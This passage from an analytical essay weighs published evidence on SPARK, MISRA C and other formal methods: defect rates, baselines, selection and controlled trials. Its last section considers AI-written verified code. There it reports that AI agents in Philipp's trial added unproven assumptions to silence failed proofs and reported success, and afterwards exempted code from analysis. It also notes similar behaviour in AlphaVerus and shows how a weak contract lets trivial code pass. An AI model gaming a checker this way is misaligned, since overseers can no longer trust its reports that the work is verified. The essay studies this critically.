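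For private systems, the reviewers had to rely on interviews with the developers or on documents the developers had often written themselves. Eight of the 32 entries, including the C-130J, have no figure for effort. The review still repeats the 80 percent saving on testing for the C-130J and calls the project one of the first in which formal methods proved economically advantageous. It also states that tracing bugs from test results "has been found" to cost more than formal analysis. Its source appears to be an argument by Croxford and Sutton that gives no figures.

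The SHOLIS entry contains two similar slips, one in each direction. Huang and colleagues write that the system had 0.22 defects per KLOC after ten years of operational service. Chapman had published the same figure in 2005, only eight years after the project's date of 1997, and the Royal Navy was still evaluating the system in 2000. Perhaps nobody found another defect in the meantime, but it seems more likely that the ten years of service were added as people repeated an old figure. Huang and colleagues also write that the proofs took 19 person-years, which was the effort for the whole project. By King and colleagues' percentages, the proofs on the specification and the code took about 1.2 person-years. A review can make a supplier's figure look more authoritative without adding any evidence, and it can also make the proofs look like 15 times as much work as they were.

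### The student satellite that survived

Supporters of SPARK often cite the Vermont Lunar CubeSat, a ten-centimetre cube built at Vermont Technical College, whose control software was written in SPARK. It went into orbit in November 2013. According to Carl Brandon and Peter Chapin, who worked on it, 12 university satellites shared the launch. Eight were never heard from, three made contact but stopped working within about four months, and the Vermont satellite worked for two years, until it fell back into the atmosphere.

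The Vermont satellite's success was an achievement for a small college, and the comparison has an advantage over most SPARK figures because the other satellites flew on the same rocket at the same time. But only one satellite represents SPARK. If the language made no difference and one satellite out of 12 was going to last, the chance that it would be this one is one in 12, or about 8 percent. That is suggestive at best, and it doesn't account for selective reporting. If the Vermont satellite had failed, probably nobody would have published a comparison of programming languages on that launch.

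A silent satellite may have had a software fault, a flat battery or an antenna that did not unfold, and these can look identical from the ground. SPARK can help only with software faults. Suppose ordinary student software works in orbit 70 percent of the time and SPARK software always does. With the same hardware, a SPARK satellite would then be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely to succeed as an ordinary one. A single success is therefore weak evidence that SPARK helps, with odds of only 1.4 to 1 over no effect, even on an assumption very favourable to SPARK.

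A better test would compare every student satellite flown with SPARK software, including any that failed, to satellites from colleges with similar experience. Even then, a team willing to learn SPARK for a student project is probably also more careful than most about soldering and batteries, which could explain a lower failure rate.

### What selection cannot explain

One success is enough to show that engineers can build a flight program in SPARK, or prove a 250,000-line system free of run-time errors, so these claims need no random sample. Huang and colleagues treat feasibility as settled and ask instead about scale, training and cost. iFACTS disproves the claim that such methods work only on toy programs, however many other projects failed, but a buyer can't infer from it what to expect from an average team.

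Tests arranged in advance are also less exposed to selection. Rockwell Collins planted two subtle errors in the microcode it sent to SRI, to see whether the proofs would find them, and SRI found both. Woodcock and colleagues report that SRI could have missed them only by failing to carry out the proofs. Tokeneer's measurements were also planned before anyone knew the result, and outsiders could correct the defect count because the whole archive was released. Selection still affected the decision to run a demonstration and the choice of a small, well-understood task, but a bad outcome would have been harder to hide.

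A warranty is stronger evidence than a reported defect density because a firm can keep quiet about a poor result but still has to pay for repairs if it promised them before starting. In his 2005 slides, Chapman challenged contractors to "have the nerve to bid such a project", with a warranty, below the price of a traditional process. If a firm offered those terms on every contract and stayed in business, that would be better evidence of its typical result than any table of selected projects. Of the five Praxis projects, only MULTOS CA has a published warranty, which lasted one year.

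Praxis did not publish only its best results. The figures of 0.75 defects per KLOC for CDIS and 0.22 for SHOLIS both miss the target of 0.1 that Chapman recommended to buyers. When he compared Praxis's record with other disciplined approaches, such as the Team Software Process, he used the results reported for those approaches. That is fairer than a comparison with an industry average, since both sets of figures were probably selected in similar ways. It also leads to a more modest claim. Chapman says in his slides that Praxis's results were as good or better, and he acknowledges that projects using the Team Software Process can also deliver 0.1 defects per KLOC.

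Selection can't easily explain the lowest defect densities if the norm is as high as 1. In the model of the 20 firms, MULTOS CA's 0.04 is then 2.9 standard deviations below the middle, and about one project in 600 would do as well by luck. Praxis can't have had hundreds of unpublished projects of that size, and another of its projects, SAWCS, came close at 0.05. But if comparable teams normally reach 0.2 without the method, 0.04 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the middle, and about one project in 14 would do as well by luck.

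## Missing baselines and the skill of the team

Whether a rate of 0.04 defects per KLOC is extraordinary depends on what similar teams achieve without SPARK. Suppliers often compare their results with an "industry norm", which implies a measured baseline. Lockheed claimed that its C-130J code was ten times better than the norm for Level A software, but neither Praxis nor Amey gave a figure for that norm when they repeated the claim.

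### Where the norm comes from

Hall took the averages in his chart of defects in delivered software from a 2000 book by Capers Jones, an American consultant who collects data on software projects. Jones gives an average for organisations at each level of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), the Software Engineering Institute's five-level scale for how well an organisation defines, measures and controls its work. The averages fall from 7.50 defects per KLOC at level 1 to 1.05 at level 5. The last bar in Hall's chart shows Praxis at 0.04.

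That bar compares one project, the MULTOS CA smart-card system, with averages over many. Praxis's five published projects had about 160 known defects in 373,000 lines, or 0.43 per KLOC. That average is about 2.4 times better than level 5, while the chart suggests 26 times. The pooled figure is a little harsh because CDIS, the oldest project, accounts for most of the defects. Without CDIS, the rate is 0.07, which is 15 times better than level 5. Either comparison is fairer than comparing a firm's best large project with other firms' averages.

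Other baselines are looser. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble* wrote that 1 error per KLOC counts as "world-class" in some areas of safety-critical software. The same post gives about 23 errors per KLOC for the C-130J and contrasts this with Praxis's best result of 1 error per 25 KLOC. The C-130J figure probably comes from the outside analysis of the aircraft, which counted anomalies of every kind, whereas Praxis counted defects after delivery. The figures differ by a factor of almost 600, and nobody could say how much of that difference is due to the code.

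A National Academies committee looked for better evidence but found little, reporting in 2007 that complete and reliable data on how well particular development approaches work "are hard to come by". For this reason, its report largely avoids endorsing or criticising particular methods. The committee found no established universal correlation between following a process and getting dependable software. It still thought that safe languages, static analysis and formal methods were likely to make dependable software cheaper, but a supplier could not use this expert judgement to calculate a percentage saving.

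*On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied users of Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, using grounded theory, which builds explanations from what participants report. This is a good way to learn how proof changes people's work, but it isn't designed to measure how many defects proof prevents.

### Teams that rely on process

The most useful baseline for Praxis would be teams that were just as careful but did not use SPARK or machine-checked proof. Some such teams have published results. In the Team Software Process (TSP), engineers log their hours and defects, and review their own designs and code before anyone runs the program. Chapman calls TSP "technology neutral" because it leaves the choice of language open.

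In 2003 Noopur Davis and Julia Mullaney of the Software Engineering Institute summarised results from about 20 TSP projects. The average was 0.06 defects per KLOC in the delivered software, and the worst project had 0.2. Here is how MULTOS CA's 0.04 looks against each baseline:

| Baseline | Defects per KLOC | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average at CMM level 1 | 7.50 | 188-fold |
| Average at CMM level 3 | 4.73 | 118-fold |
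| Average at CMM level 5 | 1.05 | 26-fold |
| "World-class" safety-critical software | 1 | 25-fold |
| Average of the TSP projects | 0.06 | 1.5-fold |

Even the 1.5-fold gain could easily be luck. A team with a true rate of 0.06 defects per thousand lines would average six defects in 100,000 lines, but would have four or fewer about 28 percent of the time. It would also deliver a program of Tokeneer's size with no known defects more than half the time.

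The TSP figures have the same weaknesses as Praxis's. The institute developed and promotes the process, the teams were probably among the more committed ones, and a low defect count can mean that few people used the software. Because they share these weaknesses, the two sets of figures are reasonably comparable, and they are nearly the same.

Cleanroom, a method from IBM, is harder to compare. Developers using it argue on paper, without running the code, that each piece meets its specification, and a separate group then tests the program by sampling typical use. The method therefore includes some proof, but people do it in review meetings and no tool checks it. IBM's early projects typically reported between two and four errors per KLOC, counted from the first time anyone ran the code. Testing on Praxis's SHOLIS project found about 39 percent of its 330 faults, or nearly 5 per KLOC. These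 figures don't show that Cleanroom was better, because the SHOLIS tests may have been more thorough and the line counts may differ. They do suggest that teams without a proof tool can give testers code of similar quality.

Croxford cites a task force of the National Cyber Security Partnership, an American industry group, that named only three practices as effective for producing software with few defects: correctness by construction, the Team Software Process and Cleanroom. The list is an endorsement of Praxis, as he presents it, but two of the three methods do not use SPARK, so the list gives no reason to credit the language with the low defect rates.

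Chapman asked in his slides what would happen if a team combined SPARK with TSP. The two might remove the same defects. If careful review already catches nine in ten of the mistakes that SPARK's tools catch, adding SPARK would lower defect density only slightly, however well SPARK does alone. It would still provide certainty about particular kinds of error, which no review can.

### Can anyone else do it?

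Praxis chose the method, wrote the tools and staffed the projects, so the published results reflect the combined effect of all three. The engineers who did the proofs on SHOLIS, for example, already had years of experience with formal methods. Such a firm also attracts people who enjoy precise work, and they might write unusually good code in any language.

The culture of an organisation can have the same effect. The National Academies committee attributed the excellent record of avionics software largely to a safety culture of meticulous attention to detail and aversion to risk. It suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the culture its demands produce. On this view, an aircraft firm that adopts SPARK would have had good software anyway.

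At the end of their paper on Tokeneer, Barnes and colleagues asked, "can it be followed by anyone other than the professionals at Praxis?" They said they had already tried this with student interns, but called the outcome "another story for another time".

The trial seems to have taken place in 2004. Chapman's slides have an entry called "Tokeneer 2" about interns learning correctness by construction and SPARK that summer. The next line, for spring 2005, is about making the deliverables fully compliant with the Common Criteria. So the interns probably extended or reworked Tokeneer, and somebody may then have had to finish the work. Neither Chapman nor Barnes and colleagues report the number of interns, their training, the size of the program or its defects, or mention a second group that worked without the method.

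Croxford, of Praxis, lists "Can be learnt quickly and effectively" among the conclusions from the NSA case study, and quotes Randolph Johnson of the NSA on a "reasonable learning curve". Praxis's own staff wrote Tokeneer, so the original project can't show how quickly anyone learns the method. The interns' results could, if they did well. Johnson also co-wrote the 2006 paper, which warns of a steep learning curve. Perhaps by "reasonable" he meant learning to read Z, which takes less time than learning to write it.

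### The two halves of CDIS

A comparison inside one firm removes some of these differences. Praxis's CDIS almost certainly contained no SPARK, but it mixed formal and informal design. *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) used fault records that Praxis provided to test whether the formally designed parts turned out better.

Finney (1998) recounts the analysis in detail in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*. The researchers grouped the modules by how Praxis had designed them. The formal designs used VDM (a notation for describing data and operations on it), finite state machines, or VDM with CCS (a notation for processes that run at the same time). Praxis designed the rest, including the user interface, informally. The researchers then counted the changes programmers made to each kind of module in response to about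 3,000 fault reports before delivery, and did the same for the period up to June 1994.

| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 102,000 | about 78,000 |
| Changes before delivery, per KLOC | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per KLOC | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the two kinds of code needed almost the same number of changes. After delivery, the informal code needed 2.8 times as many (126 changes against 59), a gap far too large to be due to chance.

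Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules, which it gave to its best developers. The user interface was designed informally, and people notice faults on a screen sooner than faults in a background process. Either the choice of developers or the visibility of the faults could produce a gap in the counts even if VDM had no effect. Pfleeger and Hatton concluded that they had "no compelling evidence that formal design techniques alone produced code of higher quality", but they thought that formal design combined with other techniques had produced highly reliable code.

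Their comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of formal specification. Praxis had formally specified the core of the system before anyone designed a module, so both halves of the code may have benefited. The researchers noticed that the modules were unusually simple and loosely connected whichever way Praxis had designed them. They thought this might be a result of the specification, but Praxis's usual style might equally explain it.

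Finney calls the formally designed code's 0.58 remarkable beside other published projects, which Hatton had found to range from 1.4 to 30. But the informal code, at 1.61, is near the low end of that range, and by Jones's averages it falls between levels 4 and 5. So Praxis's people did well even where they had not used formal design, and the further gain from formal design, at most 2.8-fold, is modest next to the differences between firms.

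Finney's figures also show how much the defect density of CDIS depends on what is counted and over what period. The published density is 0.75 per KLOC for the first 16 months. Over two years, the 185 changes after delivery in the table come to about 1.0 per KLOC, and the 273 problems in the records come to about 1.5.

Pfleeger and Hatton blamed part of their difficulty on timing. They wrote that people tend to think of evaluating a method only after they have used it, when careful measurement is difficult or impossible. If Praxis had planned the comparison in 1990, it could have divided its best developers between the two kinds of module.

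### Two companies build the same gate

Unlike the NSA's Tokeneer project, its forerunner had a comparison group. *Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes how a customer of high-assurance software hired two companies to build the same system. The customer was presumably the NSA, since James Widmaier later co-authored the Tokeneer paper for the agency.

The system controlled a gate. A visitor swiped a card, the software looked the person up in a database, and the visitor typed a four-digit code, with three attempts allowed. A guard could override the machine. The customer asked for 99 transactions in 100 to run without a critical failure, such as a frozen system, a rejected valid card or an intruder let through. The customer also planted two faults in the written requirements to see which company would find them.

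One company had reached level 4 of the CMM and used a conventional sequence of phases, with object-oriented design. The other used Specware, a tool from the Kestrel Institute that turns formal specifications into C++ code and can help prove things about the specifications. The companies had equal funding and deadlines, and could ask the customer unlimited questions. Carol Smidts's group at the University of Maryland then ran 7,000 tests on each program, 200 for each of the 35 most common ways of using the gate. SPRE, the firm that later tested Tokeneer, checked the models behind the tests.

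| | Mature process | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 83 hours | 178 hours |
| Design | 211 hours | 52 hours |
| Implementation | 47 hours | 283 hours |
| Integration and test | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Management | 385 hours | 8 hours |
| Total | 762 hours | 557 hours |
| Lines of C++ | 296 | 398 |
| Reliability per transaction | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Both programs missed the reliability target of 0.99. The developers of the conventional program ran 16 tests and declared it "100% reliable", but it then failed critically in 44 of 100 transactions. The formal program failed in 23 of 100.

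The formal team found both planted faults, and Widmaier and colleagues credit its advantage to the extra time it spent on the requirements. They estimate that its reliability could have reached 0.98 if it had documented and removed two errors that came up in its requirements review. The rules forbade the customer from telling one team what the other had found, so the conventional team built its gate from the faulty requirements and the testers judged it against the corrected ones.

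Neither company applied its method properly. The formal team ran into a bug in Specware's code generator, fell behind, and never proved anything about its specification. The conventional team lost its discipline as time and money ran short, and Widmaier and colleagues thought it slipped from level 4 to between levels 1 and 2. It had also given a junior engineer work with tools that the company was using for the first time. The experiment therefore compares two projects in trouble. With only one project for each method, it also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people, since one project had two scientists who worked together throughout and the other had a team of seven.

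### The claim of lower cost

Barnes and colleagues cite this experiment, along with the article about TSP, for their claim that Tokeneer's method now costs less per line than traditional ones. They cite the journal version, *Producing reliable software* (Smidts, Huang and Widmaier, 2002). Its abstract reports no such saving and states that neither method met the reliability objectives within the cost and schedule limits.

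The hours in the conference paper give some support for a narrower claim, that the formal team was cheaper. It spent 557 hours, or 1.4 per line, while the conventional team spent 762, or 2.6 per line. But the whole difference is in management. Without it, the formal team spent 549 hours and the conventional team 377, and the formal team spent slightly more per line, 1.38 hours against 1.27. The conventional team had seven people on a 300-line program, including a process engineer and someone in charge of quality, so it was always going to look expensive. Widmaier and colleagues think its level 4 process may not have scaled down well.

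Barnes and colleagues may also have taken only the cost of the traditional method from the study and compared it with their own. If a working day is eight hours, Tokeneer's core took 0.21 hours a line, about a twelfth of the conventional team's 2.6. That would support the sentence as they wrote it. The conventional project would still be a poor baseline, because Tokeneer's core has over 30 times as many lines as the conventional gate program, and fixed costs such as management add the most per line to the smallest jobs. The conventional program was also a failure. Nobody would choose to buy software at that price and quality, so being cheaper proves little.

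The gate study offers a better comparison for Tokeneer's reliability. Two other suppliers had built a similar kind of access control, and their programs failed 23 and 44 times in 100. SPRE put Tokeneer's reliability above .9999. Some of the difference comes from the conditions, since Praxis spent about three times as many hours, had an existing system to consult, and did not have out-of-scope failures counted against it. Those advantages are unlikely to explain a more than thousandfold gap in failure rates, so Praxis very probably did much better work than either company. The missing intern results might have helped to show whether another firm would have done as well with Praxis's method, or Praxis as well with another method.

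### A gateway at British Aerospace

A smaller trial at British Aerospace in the 1990s came closer to isolating the effect of the method. Finney describes how two teams separately developed a trusted gateway, a device that reads messages and sends each to a high-security or low-security port according to its classification. Both teams followed the firm's usual design process, but one also used formal specification in VDM.

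In the first phase a single engineer on each side analysed the requirements, and a central group logged their questions to the customer. The engineer who wrote the formal specification asked about 60, and the other about 40. Finney calculated from the published percentages that each had asked about 24 questions on what the system should do. The difference was in questions about data (roughly 19 against 4) and exceptional conditions (roughly 8 against 3). The first engineer's questions exposed an exception that the customer had left out of the requirements. The other engineer missed it, which caused serious trouble later in the project.

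This is a believable account of how a formal notation helps. You cannot write the type of a piece of data without deciding what values it may take, so you have to ask. But the evidence comes from two people, one of whom may just have been more inquisitive. The formal side also had an intensive week of training, while the others had informal help with their tools. In the design phase the firm assigned engineers with different levels of experience to the two sides, and Finney thinks this must affect most of the later comparisons.

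### Students who volunteer

More teams would help to average out such differences between people, and universities have enough students to form them. Ann Sobel, a lecturer, and Michael Clarkson, one of her students, published an experiment in 2002 that seemed to show a large benefit. Students worked in teams, mostly of two, to write a simulation of a lift system. Six teams were made up of students who had taken courses in formal methods, and 11 of students who had not. All six formal teams' programs passed six test cases, compared with those of only five of the other teams.

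In *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, Berry and Tichy (2003) reconstructed the data and agreed that the difference between the formal and ordinary teams was statistically significant. If the training made no difference, all six failures would fall among the ordinary teams about one time in 27. The number of formal teams is in some doubt, because an earlier paper by Sobel gives four, but Clarkson told Berry and Tichy that six was correct. With four, the chance would rise to about one in 11.

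Berry and Tichy objected mainly to the makeup of the groups. The formal students had volunteered for a harder set of courses, with extra classes outside normal hours. The investigators argued that the groups were equivalent because their scores on the ACT, a university entrance test, did not differ. But on a later test of questions from a graduate admissions exam in computer science, the formal students answered 36 percent more questions correctly than the average final-year student. Berry and Tichy thought the courses alone were unlikely to have raised general analytic skill by that much. They thought the volunteers were probably stronger to begin with, in ways the entrance test had missed.

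Berry had earlier suggested that this also explains many industrial successes with formal methods. People who are keen to use the methods tend to be good at finding the heart of a problem and organising their work, and would improve almost any project.

Berry and Tichy raised other problems:

- The formal students had more teaching, so any extra course might have helped them.
- They knew they were part of a trial, and what their teacher hoped to see.
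- None of the ordinary teams handed in a design, so nobody knows how they worked. Some may have started coding at once.
- Six test cases are too few for something as intricate as lift scheduling.
- Nobody recorded how long the teams took, so a slower method could have looked better simply because its users worked harder.

They proposed training every student in formal methods, then randomly assigning formal and informal versions of the task just before the work began. Any difference in talent or enthusiasm between the two groups would then be due to chance.

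Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, defended the experiment as valid. They attributed many of the supposed faults to their critics' misunderstanding and described others as inherent in an educational experiment. The last point is fair, and Berry and Tichy had already accepted that a university can't force students to take a course. That explains why the groups were unequal, but it doesn't correct for the difference between them. Sobel and Clarkson were right to try the experiment, but its result is what one would expect either if formal methods help or if good students choose formal methods.

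### Why more data would not settle it

All these comparisons involve few teams, but a larger sample would not necessarily answer the question. Researchers have used very large samples from code-sharing sites to study whether some programming languages lead to fewer bugs than others. None of this work concerns SPARK or MISRA C, but it faces difficulties that would also apply to them.

In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, published a study of 729 GitHub projects containing about 80 million lines of code in 17 languages, not including Ada. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained words such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They then used regression to relate the number of fixes to the language, allowing for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of changes. They found a significant association for 11 languages and described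 the effect of language on quality as modest.

Emery Berger, Jan Vitek and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in 2019 and could repeat only part of it. Some of the files that the original study had classed as TypeScript were really translation files that also ended in ".ts". Developers who reread a sample of the supposed bug fixes for Berger's group judged about a third of them to be something else. After the group corrected the data and the statistics, four languages still showed an association with defects, but its practical size was very small. Ray's group published a rebuttal.

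Both sides were arguing about errors that somebody could in principle correct. A larger problem would remain with perfect data. Suppose that skilled teams leave 0.2 defects per KLOC and ordinary teams leave 1.0, whatever language they use. If 60 percent of the teams that choose a strict language are skilled, against 20 percent of the rest, the averages are

strict language: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52

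other languages: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.84

and the strict language seems to cut defects by 38 percent, though it does nothing. With ten projects the true pattern might be lost in the noise. With 10,000 the estimate would be very close to 38 percent, with a narrow margin of error, and it would still be wrong. More data reduces the error due to chance but leaves the error due to skill where it was.

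A researcher who knew which teams were skilled could compare teams of equal skill, and the 38 percent would disappear. GitHub records how many people worked on a project and how often they changed it, but not how skilled they are. Berger's group thought too many such sources of bias remained for this data to support a meaningful comparison of bug rates between languages.

Carlo Furia, Richard Torkar and Robert Feldt later analysed the same GitHub data with Bayesian methods, which give a range of more and less probable effects. They pointed out how much depended on characteristics of individual projects other than the language. In a further study they used results from Google's programming contest, Code Jam, where everyone solves the same problems. Language mattered little there compared with other factors. They analysed the contest data once by looking for associations and once after writing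 down which factors they assumed to cause which, and the answers differed considerably.

To do the same for SPARK, a researcher would have to assume why the teams that use it are skilled. Some choose it because they are already skilled, and some become more careful because the tools keep rejecting their code. The researcher should adjust for skill that teams had before using SPARK, since it is a confounder, but adjusting for skill that SPARK produced would remove part of the language's benefit. Defect counts alone are not enough to separate the two.

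## What the figures can say about AI-generated code

Every figure so far describes code that people wrote. AI systems now write code too, and several researchers propose accepting AI-written code only if a machine has checked it. A person specifies what the program must do, and a language model writes it in a language suited to checking. A tool then checks the program and reports any errors, and the model revises it until it passes. The check can require a proof if the program is in SPARK, while a MISRA C checker looks for rule violations, which guarantees much less.

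If AI-generated code comes with a proof that it is correct, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check, so an unreliable model that tries often enough can produce a reliable program. The published figures for SPARK and MISRA C may not be a sound basis for forecasting the quality and cost of such programs.

### The forecasts and their evidence

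Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that powerful AI should run only as software that carries a proof of its good behaviour. AI would discover the algorithm, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would control the specification and write it with help from AI. Their evidence that this will soon be practical comes mostly from mathematics. In 2020 one AI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a large collection, and in 2022 another proved 82.6 percent. They also cite two software examples: seL4, an operating system kernel that people proved correct with "gargantuan effort", and Dafny, a language with a built-in prover.

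In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a broader programme in which an AI system would come with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier to show that the system stays within them. Two of their examples concern ordinary software. AI could translate programs from C into Rust with a proof that both versions behave alike, and replace faulty old infrastructure code with verified versions. They expect the cost per system to fall because many later systems would share the expense of the specifications and tools. They don't mention Dassault's proofs, a small measured example, which took about a person-month to set up and almost nothing to rerun. They cite bridges to show what quantified safety can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later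 cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. That improvement of 60 times or more is measured against a historical baseline, and better steel and regular inspection are among the likely confounders.

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that for most systems, proving the absence of bugs costs more than the bugs do. He expects AI to make verification "vastly cheaper" and bring it into the mainstream, so that eventually nobody needs to look at AI-written code. His cost figures come from seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to prove correct, or about half a person-day per line.

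None of these three forecasts relies on a defect rate or a saving from a SPARK or MISRA C project. Anyone who cites Tokeneer or the C-130J to support them is making a new argument and has to defend it separately.

Using seL4 as the baseline also makes the possible saving look large. Tokeneer's core took 75 person-days to write and prove, or less than 0.01 person-days per line. The seL4 proof alone took about 65 times as much effort per line, because Praxis proved only selected properties of Tokeneer. Some verification therefore already took fairly little effort in 2003, and AI can save less there.

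The best-known critique of such plans hardly affects the narrow proposal about code. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a proof tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only the program's internal workings. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On that estimate, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

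Dickson still expects such tools to be worthwhile for ruling out internal bugs. Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Agents that write SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a direct trial of the proposal at the German security firm secunet. Philipp used AI agents, in which a language model works through a long task by running tools and reading the results. The agents wrote cryptographic routines, network protocols and a secure messaging client, along with the contracts and proofs. A human supervisor gave general direction, chose between alternatives and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs. Halfway through, Philipp switched to another company's model, mainly to save money, and noticed no change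 in quality.

The collection has 77,700 lines, and the tools proved all 49,280 of its verification conditions. People wrote one module, a hash map of 1,800 lines that came with ready-made contracts and accounts for 5,039 of the conditions. That leaves about 75,900 lines and 44,000 conditions for the agents' code. The proofs for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange routine cover what the code should compute, while those for the network protocols and the schemes meant to withstand quantum computers mostly cover only run-time errors.

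Philipp reports three problems that got past the prover:

| Problem | What it passed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent told the tool to assume facts that it could not prove | The prover | Human review |
| An encoding routine always used two bits per value, which is right only for the smallest version of the FrodoKEM scheme | Every proof, and the official tests for the smallest version | The official tests for the larger versions |
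| The code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, combined two fields in the wrong order when deriving keys | Every proof, and the opening exchange of the connection | The first encrypted message to an independent SSH program |

He gives no defect density, and calculating one from the table would be a mistake. Dividing the two coding faults by 75,900 lines gives 0.03 per KLOC, slightly lower than the 0.04 for Praxis's smart-card system. But he chose these faults as examples, and tests found both during development. Several modules are only prototypes. The agents also copied the FrodoKEM code for each version instead of writing it once, which inflates the line count.

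Other measurements concern other languages. A JetBrains study from March 2025, cited by Willison (2025) in *9th December 2025*, found promising results for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Dafny and two similar tools for Python and Rust. Success in such a trial means that the prover accepted the model's output. These trials do not measure how many defects remain or what the same program would have cost by another method.

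### What carries over whoever wrote the code

A sound proof of a stated property holds no matter who wrote the code, so a SPARK proof that a program cannot overflow is as good for an AI agent's code as for Praxis's. This is the most useful lesson from the SPARK projects for forecasts about AI.

The property may be narrow, however. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and specifications from 0 to 7. A SPARK proof of absence of run-time errors would score about 9 as verification but only about 3 as a specification, the level for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A function that always returns zero would pass, even if it was meant to compute something else.

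The guarantee also depends on what the programmer left out of the proof. SPARK lets a programmer state assumptions that the tool accepts without proof, and mark code that the tool should not analyse. Philipp's agents added assumptions to get rid of failed proofs. After he forbade that, they marked code as exempt in many places. Human programmers also exempt code, and one of Tokeneer's five faults was in a function that the team had hidden from the analyser. Anyone can search a program for exemptions, but a person has to judge whether they are justified, because some code, such as the handling of network connections, has to stay outside SPARK.

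Kleppmann also assumes a very small proof checker, as do Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe one of a few hundred lines. SPARK's prover is much larger. It turns the code into conditions to be proved and passes them to several solvers, each a complicated program that may have faults. An agent that submits thousands of variations has more chances than a human programmer to hit such a fault by accident.

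A defect rate does not carry over in the same way. It depends on how often a particular team made each kind of mistake and on how many its checks missed:

residual defects = sum over kinds of error of (errors made × share that the checks miss)

Suppose a human team makes ten coding slips and one misreading of the requirements per thousand lines, and its checks miss 1 percent of the slips and 30 percent of the misreadings. That leaves 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 defects per thousand lines. With the same checks, a model that made half as many slips and twice as many misreadings would make fewer mistakes, seven instead of eleven, but leave more defects, 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. The published figures give only the total for each project, so they can't be adjusted for code written by a model.

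### Would a model's defects look like Praxis's?

Applying Praxis's 0.04 to AI-written SPARK would require at least four things to stay the same. (It would also require ignoring the 70 percent of that system that was not in SPARK.)

One is the mix of errors. The two coding faults in Philipp's table are both misreadings of a published standard. A tired person could easily make the same mistakes, and a run-time proof would miss them whoever wrote the code. These faults show that models make such errors but not how often. Models may also repeat errors more than people do. If one model misunderstands a standard and writes a hundred programs, all hundred may have the same fault, whereas a hundred human teams would probably make different mistakes. The average defect rate could then look reassuringly low even though one fault affects every system at once.

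It is harder to assume that AI-generated code would be written from specifications of the same quality. Praxis spent 37 percent of its Tokeneer effort on requirements, specification and design, and its customer reviewed the result. Barnes and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 percent of requirements failures come from misunderstandings about the system's environment or changes in it. A model that works only from a document cannot correct the document's errors about the world. In the British Aerospace trial, the engineer who used formal specification asked the customer about 60 questions. An agent could ask questions too, but somebody would have to spend time answering them.

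Under the forecasts, human code reading is the part of the old process that would most clearly disappear. Kleppmann hopes that people will no longer look at AI-written code, and Tegmark and Omohundro write that people need to understand only the specification and the checker. But in the assessment of military aircraft software, people reading the code found about 60 percent of the anomalies, and a reader found Tokeneer's misplaced "and" in less than an hour. Philipp's supervisor reviewed the agents' work, but probably not line by line. Carefully reading the 3,800 lines of SSH code at 200 lines an hour would take 19 hours, and the supervisor spent about 16 hours in total on SSH and two other modules.

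The last assumption is that the author isn't trying to satisfy the checker by any available means. Human programmers want to pass their checks too, but they usually know what the program is for. Take a procedure that should sort a list, with this contract:

```ada
procedure Sort (A : in out Int_Array)
  with Post => (for all I in A'First .. A'Last - 1 =>
                  A (I) <= A (I + 1));   -- each item <= the next
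```

A body that sets every item to zero meets the contract, and the tool will prove that it does. The contract should also have required the sorted list to contain the same items as the original. A programmer would probably never notice the gap, because no one would think to sort a list by setting every item to zero. A system that searches for any code the checker accepts could find the gap quickly.

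Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Philipp's agents did something similar when they silenced the prover and reported success. He writes that the same behaviour appeared in AlphaVerus, another system for generating verified code. The old defect rates come from teams that used the tool as one check among several, so they don't measure how many faults survive when an author aims only to pass the tool.

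### MISRA violations as a target

Working to satisfy the checker is a bigger problem with MISRA C than with SPARK, because code can pass a rule checker without doing anything useful. Even for human-written code, the NXP studies found that violation counts are weak evidence about faults. If a model rewrites code until the checker reports no violations, the final count is always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish good programs from bad ones.

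Compliance can also lose its meaning. An agent could write 2,000 plausible justifications for deviations in an afternoon, so a buyer would need to know whether a person had read them.

The available measurement concerns the sister standard for C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which four chatbots received code they had written, the text of one rule, and an instruction to fix every violation of it. The table gives the violations that each dealt with correctly:

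| Chatbot | Integer conversions that change signedness | Results of bit operations left uncast | Unchanging variables not marked constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All | All | None to fix |
| Google Gemini | About half | About half | All |
| Meta AI | 4 of 21 | All | 4 of 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | None to fix | All | 1 of 7 |

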